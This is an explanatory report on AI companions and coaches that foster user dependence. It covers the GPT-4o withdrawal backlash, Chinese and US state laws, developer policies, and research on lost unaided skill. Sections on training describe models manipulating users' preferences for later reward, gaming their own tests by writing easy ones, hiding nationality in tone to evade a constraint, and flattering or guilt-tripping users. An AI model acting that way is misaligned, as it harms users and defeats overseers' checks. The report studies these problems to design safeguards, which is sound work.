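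OpenAI cautions that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change a lot. False alarms are a serious problem when measuring anything so rare. Suppose only 0.05% of users had an unhealthy attachment, and the detection system caught all of them but also wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users. It would flag about 0.15% of users, two-thirds of them wrongly.

The estimate could also be far too low. Someone may be strongly attached to a chatbot and never write anything that reveals it. A user like Hannah, who consults the chatbot before every small decision, may show no affection for it. The 0.15% is the share of users whose messages in one week suggest emotional attachment, so we can't treat it as the share whom ChatGPT has made dependent.

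OpenAI also reported that it had improved ChatGPT's replies to such users. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Across the mental health topics they judged, the clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. The comparison measured the quality of the replies, not whether users became less reliant.

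### When the company takes the chatbot away

Kirk's participants knew from the start that they would lose their chatbot after a month, but users outside the study often don't know this in advance. A company may change or close a service for all its users at once, including those who would never have volunteered to stop. In this respect, a closure is a better test of the effects of withdrawal than a survey of people who chose to quit.

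OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is an unusually well-documented case. In August 2025, the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected comments in Japanese and English, describes the transition as immediate. One Japanese user had "cried all morning" over losing what felt like a friend. After a backlash, OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that in early 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would no longer be available from February through its API, the connection that other software uses. The notice period was less than two months.

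Users campaigned to keep GPT-4o under the slogan #Keep4o. In the posts studied in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), some users described the model as a unique individual. One believed their companion, Rui, could not exist on any other model, even with the same app and name. Another credited GPT-4o with rescuing them from anxiety and depression.

Some of the comments in *The GPT-4o Shock* were ordinary product complaints about weaker reasoning or uneven performance, not expressions of grief. Other users called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* compared successive GPT models on clinical criteria and found that empathy had not changed. Those users may have missed a familiar manner, as Tom might miss his old therapist's manner even if a new therapist were equally kind.

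Other services changed or closed in ways that would test different kinds of reliance. In 2023, Replika restricted sexual role-play, so users kept the app but found that their companions behaved differently. Soulmate, another companion app, closed altogether. Woebot, a mental health chatbot that taught CBT techniques, closed in 2025. People who had learned those techniques could keep using them without Woebot, while Soulmate users lost the relationship itself. Comparing how Woebot and Soulmate users managed a few months later would tell us more about dependence than counting sad messages in the first week.

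*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises a study by Laestadius and colleagues in which people who had become emotionally dependent on Replika reported intense loss when the company's policies or technical changes abruptly altered or ended the relationship. The abruptness matters because people with notice can save their conversations, look for help elsewhere and say goodbye.

Kirk's trial suggests that a farewell is usually harmless. At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. With four of the five versions, no more than 3.5% of those who did so felt worse afterwards. With the coldest version, about 16% did, perhaps because its impersonal replies made the goodbye unpleasant. The participants were paid volunteers who had used the chatbot for only four weeks, so these figures may greatly understate the risk for someone who has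 confided in a companion for years.

### What grief does and doesn't show

When people cry for a morning over the loss of a model, their grief is good evidence that they had formed a bond with it, whether or not anyone intended this, but weak evidence that the bond was harming them. Ruth would probably be sad to say goodbye to a therapist who had cured her, but her sadness wouldn't mean that she should never have had therapy.

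A user who posts that GPT-4o pulled them out of depression could be right. If they are like Marek, the harm comes from taking the chatbot away, but someone like Hannah would probably write much the same post. We could tell the two cases apart if somebody had recorded how the user was coping before using GPT-4o and again some weeks after it was withdrawn.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that a model that is good at emotional support can lead its users to fight its retirement. On this view, the attachment is itself a safety problem, because the company may find it hard to withdraw a model that turns out to be harmful. The warning has some support, since OpenAI did bring GPT-4o back after users protested. The protests also show that withdrawing a popular model has a downside. People campaign to save libraries and television series too, and GPT-4o's users may have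 had good reasons to value it.

The #Keep4o posts and the two-week trial probably describe different people, which would explain why one group was distraught and the other hardly noticed a change in mood. Zhao and colleagues studied people who mostly used ChatGPT for tasks and knew they would get it back, while the people who posted under #Keep4o were those who minded most and were losing GPT-4o for good. The trial's average result doesn't rule out severe distress in a few users, and the posts don't show how common such distress is.

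OpenAI could have learned more from the August switch by giving users notice and moving them to GPT-5 in random groups, a few weeks apart. Researchers could then have compared people who had just lost GPT-4o with similar people who still had it, asking both groups how they were sleeping and whom they had talked to that week. Users who seemed at risk would have needed support or an exemption. A companion that someone talks to every night may help them in the way the monthly appointment helps Marek, and a careful therapist would not stop that appointment without warning as an experiment.

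## What do laws and AI developers now require?

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services require a company to tell users in advance if it is closing a companion app. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Measures in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They also contain rules on inducing dependence, long sessions and letting users leave. Several US states regulate companion chatbots too, but mostly to prevent suicide and protect children.

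### China's rules on human-like AI

The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, gives emotional care, companionship and support as examples. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are excluded if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. The final scope is narrower than that of the December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), which didn't list these exclusions or require the interaction to be continuing.

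Whether the Measures apply to an AI coach depends on what it does, so a company can't avoid them just by calling its companion a coach. They probably wouldn't apply to an app that Ruth used only to plan train journeys, but they probably would if the app also had a name and a personality and comforted her every evening. A businesslike tool that rewrote all of Hannah's messages would probably be exempt, although it could leave her as helpless as her therapist did.

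Article 8 forbids providers to pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. City-Yuwa's translation links these elements, so a provider could argue that this ban applies only when all of them are present. Hannah stopped asking her sister for advice, so her case might qualify. The ban would be harder to apply to Tom, who had hardly any relationships to damage. The same article also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. A companion that begged a user not to cancel her subscription might break this rule even if she had used it for only a week.

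Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce dependence. The word "goal" is a problem because A/B tests can produce a coach that makes people dependent without anyone intending it. The regulator could reply that a company that sees this happening and carries on has made dependence a goal. That is a fair argument, but the regulator would have an easier case if the article also covered effects that a provider should have foreseen.

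#### Detecting dependence and interrupting long sessions

Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that the draft required systems to be able to detect emotional distress or dependence and to intervene. The final Measures are milder. Article 18 requires a provider that finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction in a user to remind them that the content comes from an AI, using a pop-up window or something equally noticeable. Article 10 also requires providers to be capable of warning users about excessive dependence, which implies that they must look for it to some extent. But the Measures don't define dependence or set a threshold for it, and a provider that checks less carefully will find fewer users it has to warn.

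The reminder would also probably not help much. The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o already knew it was software. If Hannah had asked an AI to write her message about school shoes, she would gain nothing from being told that an AI wrote it. A warning that she had asked for help with every message that month, including the easy ones, would be more useful.

Article 18 also requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. In the full text, this is a separate duty that applies to every user, although the law firm Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), presents it as a further step for users who show signs of dependence. The reminder may help someone who has lost track of time late at night, but a user can also become dependent through five-minute visits, which would not trigger it. Nobody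 in the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues averaged even half an hour a day, so a two-hour limit would probably have produced few reminders.

#### Leaving, closing and emergencies

The rule on leaving is much stricter. Article 19 requires providers to offer an easy way out and to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword. They may not obstruct the user by continuing the conversation. A companion that answered such a request by hinting that it had one more thing to tell her, as some apps did in the farewell study, would probably break this rule. It is less clear whether a casual "goodnight" counts as a request to leave, because a provider could say that it was waiting for one of its listed keywords.

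Article 20 requires providers to warn users before a service closes. If a warning is impossible, the provider must publish a notice promptly. The article doesn't set a notice period, so a day's warning might satisfy it, whereas a therapist would normally spend several sessions preparing a client for the end. It also applies only when the provider stops offering the service. OpenAI kept ChatGPT running when it withdrew GPT-4o, so a similar change in China might not require any notice under this article. Article 16 lets users copy their chat records, which someone about to lose a companion may want to keep.

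The Measures come closest to a therapist's duty not to abandon a client in their rules for users in danger. Under Article 13, a provider that notices extreme emotional swings must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, the provider must provide assistance and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 therefore requires providers to collect these contact details at registration. Such a call might save the life of someone who lives alone, like Tom. But he might also stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot if he knew it could lead to a call to his cousin.

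Children get more protection. Article 14 prohibits virtual partners and virtual relatives for anyone under 18 and requires a guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses any other service of this kind. It also requires a mode for minors with time limits and regular reminders of reality.

#### Enforcement

Providers must assess the safety of a service before launching it, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They send the report to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration. The assessment has to cover how many people use the service and for how long, but need not cover how well users manage on their own.

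The fines are small, and a ban on new users would affect a large company far more. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can first issue a warning and order the provider to correct the problem and stop registering new users. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can close the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $30,000) when the violation has harmed someone's life or health.

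Companies began responding before the rules took effect. Quartz (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba had told users they would remove tools for creating personal AI characters from Doubao, the most widely used chatbot in China, and from Qwen. This may prevent some people from becoming dependent. But people who were already attached to a character they had created lost it because of a law against dependence, although they were warned first.

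### Companion-chatbot laws in US states

By June 2026, eleven US states had passed laws on chatbots that interact with consumers, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill. Of the laws discussed here, New York's and California's are the oldest, but Washington's and Oregon's go further in regulating how a chatbot keeps a user talking.

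#### New York and California

New York's law on AI companions has applied since 5 November 2025. Its provisions protect all users, not only children, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, an operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires a notice that the user isn't talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours in a long one.

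Users can't sue under New York's law. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the state's attorney general can seek an injunction and penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. Two days of violations could cost as much as the highest fine under China's Measures.

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as a system that can give human-like replies, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that such a definition could include tutors and assistants whose main purpose isn't companionship. It might well include an AI coach that remembers a client's setback and asks kindly about it in a later conversation, although the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

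SB 243 requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is human. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report the number of crisis referrals they made to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year.

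Anyone injured by a violation of California's SB 243 can sue for an injunction and for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. But the law doesn't restrict techniques for prolonging a conversation. That is one reason Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns businesses that complying with California's law won't be enough in Washington and Oregon.

#### Washington and Oregon

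Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 will both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), a version from before final passage, mentions emotional dependency as one of the risks to minors. According to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, the enacted law requires that every user be told at the start, and then every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human. For minors, the reminder must come every hour.

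If an operator knows that a user is under 18 or directs its chatbot at minors, it must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship. Gluck lists them in full. They are prompting a child to come back for emotional support, praising her excessively to create attachment, imitating a romance, acting hurt when she wants to leave, discouraging her from taking breaks, and encouraging her to keep secrets from her parents or to spend money to keep the relationship going.

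One item on Washington's list is particularly close to the therapist's duty not to foster dependence. It covers output designed to promote isolation from family or friends, or "exclusive reliance" on the chatbot for emotional support. If Hannah were fifteen and a companion chatbot told her that her sister didn't really understand her, the operator could be in breach. The word "designed" raises the same problem as "goal" in China's Measures.

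Oregon's definition is narrower. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to qualify. The law also exempts software that operates solely for purposes such as education or productivity. A coach that discussed feelings only when the user raised them would probably fall outside the law, even if the user talked to it about her marriage every night.

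When an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, Oregon restricts systems of rewards or affirmations meant to maximise the time the user spends. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from simulating distress or loneliness, or trying to arouse guilt or sympathy, when the user wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete their account. Users in the farewell study were most put off by pleas like these and by threats to restrain them.

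The most effective tactic in that study was hinting at something still to come. Oregon's rule about goodbyes probably doesn't cover this, and a single hint is hardly a system of rewards. Washington's ban on discouraging breaks might cover it, but only if the hint served to prolong an emotional relationship. China's rule is simpler and stronger. It bars providers from using continued conversation of any kind to stop someone from leaving, and it applies to adults too.

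Violations in Washington count as unfair or deceptive acts under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets individuals sue. In Oregon, a person who has lost money or property or suffered another actual injury can sue for damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Miller Nash's *Oregon’s New AI Companion Law* notes that the attorney general has no power to enforce the law. A contented user is unlikely to sue. Parents could perhaps sue on a child's behalf, but only if they found out what the companion had been saying.

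The restrictions may also face a constitutional challenge. Gluck suggests that Oregon's limits on what a companion may say to minors could raise First Amendment concerns, because they regulate the content of conversations and not just labels and warnings. A required notice is probably easier to defend, which may help explain why notices are so common in these laws, even though they do the least to address dependence.

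#### Referral without an ending

All four states require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Oregon also requires operators to use clinical expertise to decide what else the companion should do if a user keeps expressing such thoughts after the referral. A therapist would recognise this as part of not abandoning a client, since giving someone a phone number may not be enough.

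None of the four laws requires such help for a user who isn't in danger. If Tom talked to an AI companion about his depression for thirty weeks without getting better, but never mentioned suicide, the operator wouldn't have to suggest a therapist or tell him that the conversations weren't working. Nor would it have to tell Ruth that she had reached her goal and could stop. The four laws also have no counterpart to the Chinese rule on notice before a service closes.

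Legislatures have reasons not to force apps to dismiss long-term users. A companion has no agreed end point, and dismissal might do real harm to somebody like Marek. But these reasons don't count against having an AI coach tell a user how she is doing, which is most of what Ruth needs.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The large developers have their own rules, which apply to adults as well as children. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section headed "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The section discourages replies that could contribute to a user's isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant, even when the user thinks of ChatGPT as a companion. If Tom said he preferred ChatGPT to people, a reply that followed the Model Spec could be kind to him but would also support his contact with his cousin.

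Anthropic's constitution, a similar document for its model Claude, takes a different approach. Under the version published in January 2026, relying on Claude can be acceptable, but it matters whether the person would endorse that reliance "on reflection". Claude can simply write code for someone who may not want to learn programming, but a person who is trying to learn needs a different kind of help. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while also helping her find support elsewhere.

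Hannah's reliance is more practical than emotional, so OpenAI's section on real-world ties would matter mainly because she has stopped talking to her sister. But Anthropic's test applies directly to the messages, because help that leaves her unable to answer them without help defeats her purpose.

But Anthropic's test depends on what Hannah would think if she reflected, and she believes that her therapist rescued her. If a chatbot had given her the same help and then asked whether she was happy to keep relying on it, she would probably say yes. Her answer would be better evidence if she had first spent a week replying to the messages on her own. A model that sees only today's conversation has little evidence for judging whether she would endorse her reliance on reflection.

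Neither document gives users a right they can enforce, and the companies can change the text when they like. A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The Model Spec already had a rule against flattering users when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. And rules about replies don't cover every business decision. A company could train its model to encourage friendships with other people and still choose between versions of its app by how well they retain users.

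When OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, it also committed to including emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models. Researchers at Anthropic took part in the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues. These measurements are useful checks on what users and models write, but they don't show whether users cope better or worse without the chatbot.

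### What the professional bodies add

In November 2025 the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory on generative AI chatbots and wellness apps. The association advised people not to rely on them for psychotherapy and called for safeguards against unhealthy dependence. The advisory covers even apps built without psychologists, but it is only advice, so developers who ignore it break none of the association's rules.

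The association's draft ethics code asks psychologists to hold technology they help create to its core principles. The duty to end a service that a client no longer needs appears only in its enforceable standards, so a psychologist who helped design an AI coach that never suggested stopping could say she had done what the draft asks. A critic could answer that the principles of doing good and avoiding harm imply this duty, but the draft would be clearer if it asked psychologists to apply the standards to technology too.

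Coaching bodies have a more direct interest, since AI coaches compete with their members. The International Coaching Federation's current ethics code took effect in April 2025 and applies to its members and credential holders. The federation has also published separate, voluntary standards for developers of AI coaching systems. Separate standards make sense because an ethics code for coaches can't bind a software company that employs no coaches. The Global Code of Ethics has the same limitation.

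### Which of the therapist's duties have a counterpart

The table compares the laws and the two companies' documents with three duties of a therapist. "Gap" means the law or document has no comparable requirement.

| Text | Ending when there is no benefit | Not abandoning | Building independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Measures | Gap | Partial: notice before closure, help and a call to a contact in an emergency | Partial: no inducing dependence, warnings to dependent users |
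| New York | Gap | Crisis referral only | Gap |
| California SB 243 | Gap | Crisis referral only | Gap, apart from break reminders for minors |
| Washington HB 2225 | Gap | Crisis referral only | Partial, minors only: no promoting isolation or exclusive reliance |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Gap | Crisis referral, and further help if the danger continues | Partial, minors only: no rewards to prolong use, no guilt at goodbyes |
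| OpenAI's Model Spec | Gap | Crisis resources only | Partial: no encouraging isolation or emotional reliance |
| Anthropic's constitution | Gap | Emergency referral only | Partial: reliance the user would endorse, other sources of support |

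## How could a rule against fostering dependence be written for an AI coach?

Most existing rules for chatbots deal with what the software says, such as a ban on making users feel guilty when they say goodbye. An AI coach could follow all of these rules and still leave Hannah unable to answer a message about school shoes without its help. A rule against fostering dependence must also include a way to find out what people can do without the coach.

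### Measuring what people can do alone

Suppose a company has built an AI coach for people with Hannah's original goal, which was to answer difficult messages from a former partner. It recruits volunteers and gives half of them, chosen at random, the coach for three months. The other half carry on as they would have done anyway, with whatever help they find from friends or books. Three scores, all on the same scale from 0 to 100, then describe the result:

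- A is how well the coached group handles a set of messages with the coach's help.
- F is how well the same people handle similar messages after some weeks without the coach. This is their unaided functioning.
- C is how well the comparison group handles those messages, also unaided and at the same time.

The coach's lasting benefit is F − C, and the reliance gap is A − F. In a hypothetical comparison, Coach X writes the reply as soon as a message arrives, while Coach Y asks the user for a draft and comments on it.

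| | Coach X | Coach Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a week | 9 | 1 |
| With the coach (A) | 80 | 72 |
| After a break (F) | 44 | 65 |
| Comparison group (C) | 48 | 48 |
| Lasting benefit (F − C) | −4 | +17 |
| Reliance gap (A − F) | 36 | 7 |

A company that judged the coaches by session counts or by results with the coach would choose X. But X's users ended up four points worse at answering messages than people who never had a coach, while Y's users ended up 17 points better. The two differences add up to the whole advantage of having the coach at hand:

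A − C = (F − C) + (A − F)

X's advantage is 32 with the coach and −4 without it, a drop of 36, so the whole advantage disappears when the coach is removed. Y's advantage drops by 7, from 24 to 17, so most of it remains.

The company would miss this without a comparison group. If everyone had scored 40 at the start, X's users would have risen to 44, and the company could truthfully advertise an improvement. But the people without a coach would have risen to 48, perhaps because they got some practice or because the quarrels had cooled.

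### Evidence that aided and unaided results come apart

Researchers have found something like Coach X in Turkish high schools. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand students AI help with maths problems. While they had this help, students with an ordinary chatbot, GPT Base, got grades 48% higher than students without one. Students with GPT Tutor, whose instructions were meant to protect learning, got grades 127% higher. When the researchers took the software away, the GPT Base group's grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had it.

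This harm largely disappeared with GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of solutions. F − C was negative for GPT Base and probably close to zero for GPT Tutor. Students with GPT Tutor did best while they had it, but they showed no clear lasting benefit.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people did worse on their own after only 10 to 15 minutes with a chatbot. In the first experiment, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, with or without a chatbot that would supply the answers, and then tried three more unaided. The chatbot group solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% in the other group, and skipped more of them. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and weak participants with a chatbot could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. When a second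 experiment used an unaided pretest to decide whom to exclude, the difference shrank to 71% against 77%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the chatbot group scored 76% and the other group 89%.

In the second experiment, people who had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Asking for answers may not have caused the lower score, because people who used the chatbot differently probably differed from the start, in ways that an easy three-question pretest didn't detect. Participants who had the chatbot but didn't use it solved 89%, well above the comparison group's 77%, even though both groups had worked without AI.

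Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite overall. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used it worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations. A small group had it do the writing for them and handed in much better essays than the comparison group, but the essays they wrote alone a week later were no better.

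Again, the students chose how to use the software. A twelve-week chess trial by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani comes closer to testing the effect of that choice, because the researchers randomly varied who controlled the help. The platform gave over 200 students tips at key moments, and one group could also ask for help at any time, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who could ask for help improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those who couldn't. Both groups learned more than students who had never used the platform (Glessmer, 2026), but those students weren't part of the experiment, so this is only a rough comparison.

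None of these studies tested a coach for panic attacks or family quarrels. But getting over a fear also takes practice, so a coach that does the practising for the user could plausibly cause a similar loss. The size of that loss is unknown. The chess and essay results also show that AI help can leave people more able than before.

### Why the reliance gap is a poor test by itself

Someone with poor eyesight might read 95% of an eye chart with her spectacles and 40% without them, a reliance gap of 55 points, which is far larger than coach X's. But she would also have read 40% if she had never owned spectacles, so F − C is zero, and nobody would advise her to practise reading without them. A coach that gives no help has a gap of zero, so a rule that penalised only the gap would rate that coach above the spectacles.

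A negative lasting benefit is a much better sign of harm, because it means people would have managed better if they had never used the coach. But a coach could pass that test and still take up a great deal of someone's time without helping them, so a rule should add two conditions.

One requirement could be that use does not grow while progress stalls. Suppose Tom goes from two sessions a week with an AI coach to nine, and his depression score shows no reliable change. That is a good reason for a review, though it doesn't prove the coach is at fault.

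The other condition is that the user endorses the reliance when she knows what it involves. Results with AI are a poor guide to what it involves. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after having access to AI. Those who asked for help did worse afterwards, and their results with AI overstated how well they later did without it. Hannah could overestimate her ability to write messages alone for the same reason.

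She could guess better after trying to manage alone. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students who had worked without AI guessed that using it would have raised their score a week later by 25.5 percentage points, over six times the actual effect of 3.9. Students who had been free to use AI, and had just taken a test without it, guessed 3.0. The coach should therefore ask Hannah whether she endorses her reliance only after a break, with her results in front of her.

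### Four places to put the rule

The simplest place to put the rule is in the written instructions that tell the model how to behave. Any company that builds on someone else's model can write these instructions, and GPT Tutor shows that they can make a large difference. But they don't always work. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards better ways of using the same AI tool, and test scores rose in four of them. In one of the others, written guidance got learners to paste questions into the chatbot less often but didn't raise their exam scores.

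*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes the way a company sets up the help from the work a person ends up doing, since someone can read hints passively or check a ready-made answer with great care. Coach Y might ask Hannah for a draft and get two careless words. And if the company trains its coach to keep people chatting, a written instruction about independence may not override that training.

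The company could instead put independence into the training reward. With a weight w on lasting benefit, the reward might be:

R = A + w(F − C)

Coach X would score 80 − 4w and coach Y 72 + 17w, where w is the weight on independence, so Y scores higher only if w is greater than about 0.38. If another team then adds two points for every weekly session, X scores 98 − 4w and Y scores 74 + 17w, and w has to exceed about 1.14 for Y to score higher. Any weight between 0.38 and 1.14 would then favor X instead of Y, even though nobody decided to care less about independence.

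A limit avoids this trade. The company would choose the coach with the highest reward among those whose lasting benefit is not below zero, which would exclude Coach X whatever its other scores. This suits a rule against harm better than a weight does, because no amount of user satisfaction can make up for leaving people less able. But a coach with a lasting benefit of zero passes just as one with 17 does, so the limit gives the company no reason to aim above zero.

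Both the reward and the limit need a trustworthy estimate of F − C. Fan points out that companies' usage records cover millions of conversations but don't show whether anyone became more capable when not using the tool. A randomised withdrawal test before release would provide the estimate and also detect harms that nobody had thought to forbid.

#### Running the test

The length of the break affects the result. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, which shows the initial effect of losing the help but not whether it lasts. According to Fan, a 2025 trial by Barcaui gave students a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed students for seven weeks and concluded that lasting learning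 depended on how they practised with AI during that time. It would make sense to test people twice, about a week after the coach stops and again about six weeks later. The company should also ask both groups whether they had switched to another chatbot.

The test would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss as small as coach X's four points, if scores have a standard deviation of 20. That is a small number for an app with a million users.

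Even in a large test, an average can hide serious harm to a few users. If 2% of users lose 40 points and everyone else gains one, the average still rises slightly. This is a realistic worry, since Williams and colleagues' model learned to treat a susceptible 2% of users differently from the rest. The company should therefore also report how many people in each group got reliably worse.

The test takes three months, so a company that changes its model every few weeks can't run it each time. It might reserve the full test for new coaches and major changes. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a maths-learning platform that checks what students have retained by adding randomly chosen questions, about one in every 30 items. Scores on supervised questions fell after generative AI became available, although other things about students may have changed too. Between full tests, an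 AI coach could occasionally ask users, with their consent, to try writing a message without its help.

### Rewards that come too late

A company learns whether a user can manage alone only months after the coach's replies. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, tries to raise the sum of present and future rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current reply, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

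If later rewards count, a system can gain by changing the user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, it loses 100 points by his present standards. But doing so also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new standards the system gains 100 points for each further theory. Showing him the first theory therefore lowers the system's total reward over one step but raises it over three. A coach could gain in the same way by undermining Ruth's confidence tonight and earning her gratitude at the next ten sessions.

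Myopic training sets the discount factor γ to zero, so only the present reply counts. Because the coach isn't rewarded for Ruth's later visits, it has no incentive to cultivate her dependence, but it also isn't rewarded if she is travelling alone by March. If "try this journey without me" gets a poor rating tonight, training will discourage that suggestion, no matter how well it works.

Training that rewards only immediate results can also favour harm that appears later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust afterwards. They say avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored training with a longer time horizon. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people badly. Williams and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since their simulated therapist learned to give harmful encouragement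 from training on single replies.

#### Approval from someone who looks ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to reward good long-term advice without training a model on later outcomes. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges each step by how useful it is likely to be later. The training reward for a step is its immediate reward plus this approval, with nothing added for what happens afterwards. If Hannah pasted in a message, an overseer could score "send me your draft first" higher than a finished reply, because she is more likely to learn from it and that should still help her in three months.

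The Google DeepMind researchers tried this on a model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, which its poor programs passed. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, as a separate set of tests showed. An AI coach that helps set a user's goal and later gets credit when the user reaches it could similarly steer the user toward easy goals.

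Even with MONA, the coach could win approval with advice that merely sounds wise, so the overseer must not be easily swayed by flattery. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method can't prevent sycophancy within a single reply. They also advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because it may reduce performance and the harm such systems could do was still limited. That advice needs revisiting as systems become more capable.

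Feeding the withdrawal-test results straight into the approval score to improve the overseer's judgement is risky, as another of the experiments suggests. One model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, and a second, fixed model decided whether to lend. When approval of the summary depended on how that decision turned out, the first model learned to signal nationality through its tone. A coach trained directly on test results might similarly learn to raise its score by driving away users who would have done badly on the test.

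A safer approach would be to use the results to decide whether to release a coach, and to teach overseers which kinds of help leave people more capable. The overseers would then have to understand why a kind of help works before they rewarded it. Even so, a company that tested twenty versions and released the one with the best score would be selecting for luck or an unnoticed trick. It should confirm that version's score with new people and new tasks.

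### Whose wishes count when wishes change?

Better information can't fully fix the endorsement condition, because help can change what a client wants. Hannah came to therapy wanting to answer the messages herself, and the help she got was part of the reason she stopped wanting to. If an AI coach had changed her in this way, her satisfaction would be weak evidence in the coach's favour.

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns to soothe her worries about her health, because that pleases her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

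They compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve, and find serious faults in all of them. A coach that served only Hannah's initial preferences would hold her to her original goal even if she had good reasons to drop it. If it served only her final preferences, it could change her until she was easy to please. They also consider a stricter standard, under which a system must do at least as well as no system by every set of preferences the person might have. Like F − C, this standard compares the system with its absence, but it can rule out nearly everything. On her first day, Ruth would have rated a two-stop train journey as far worse than staying at home, and she needed a therapist who would change her mind.

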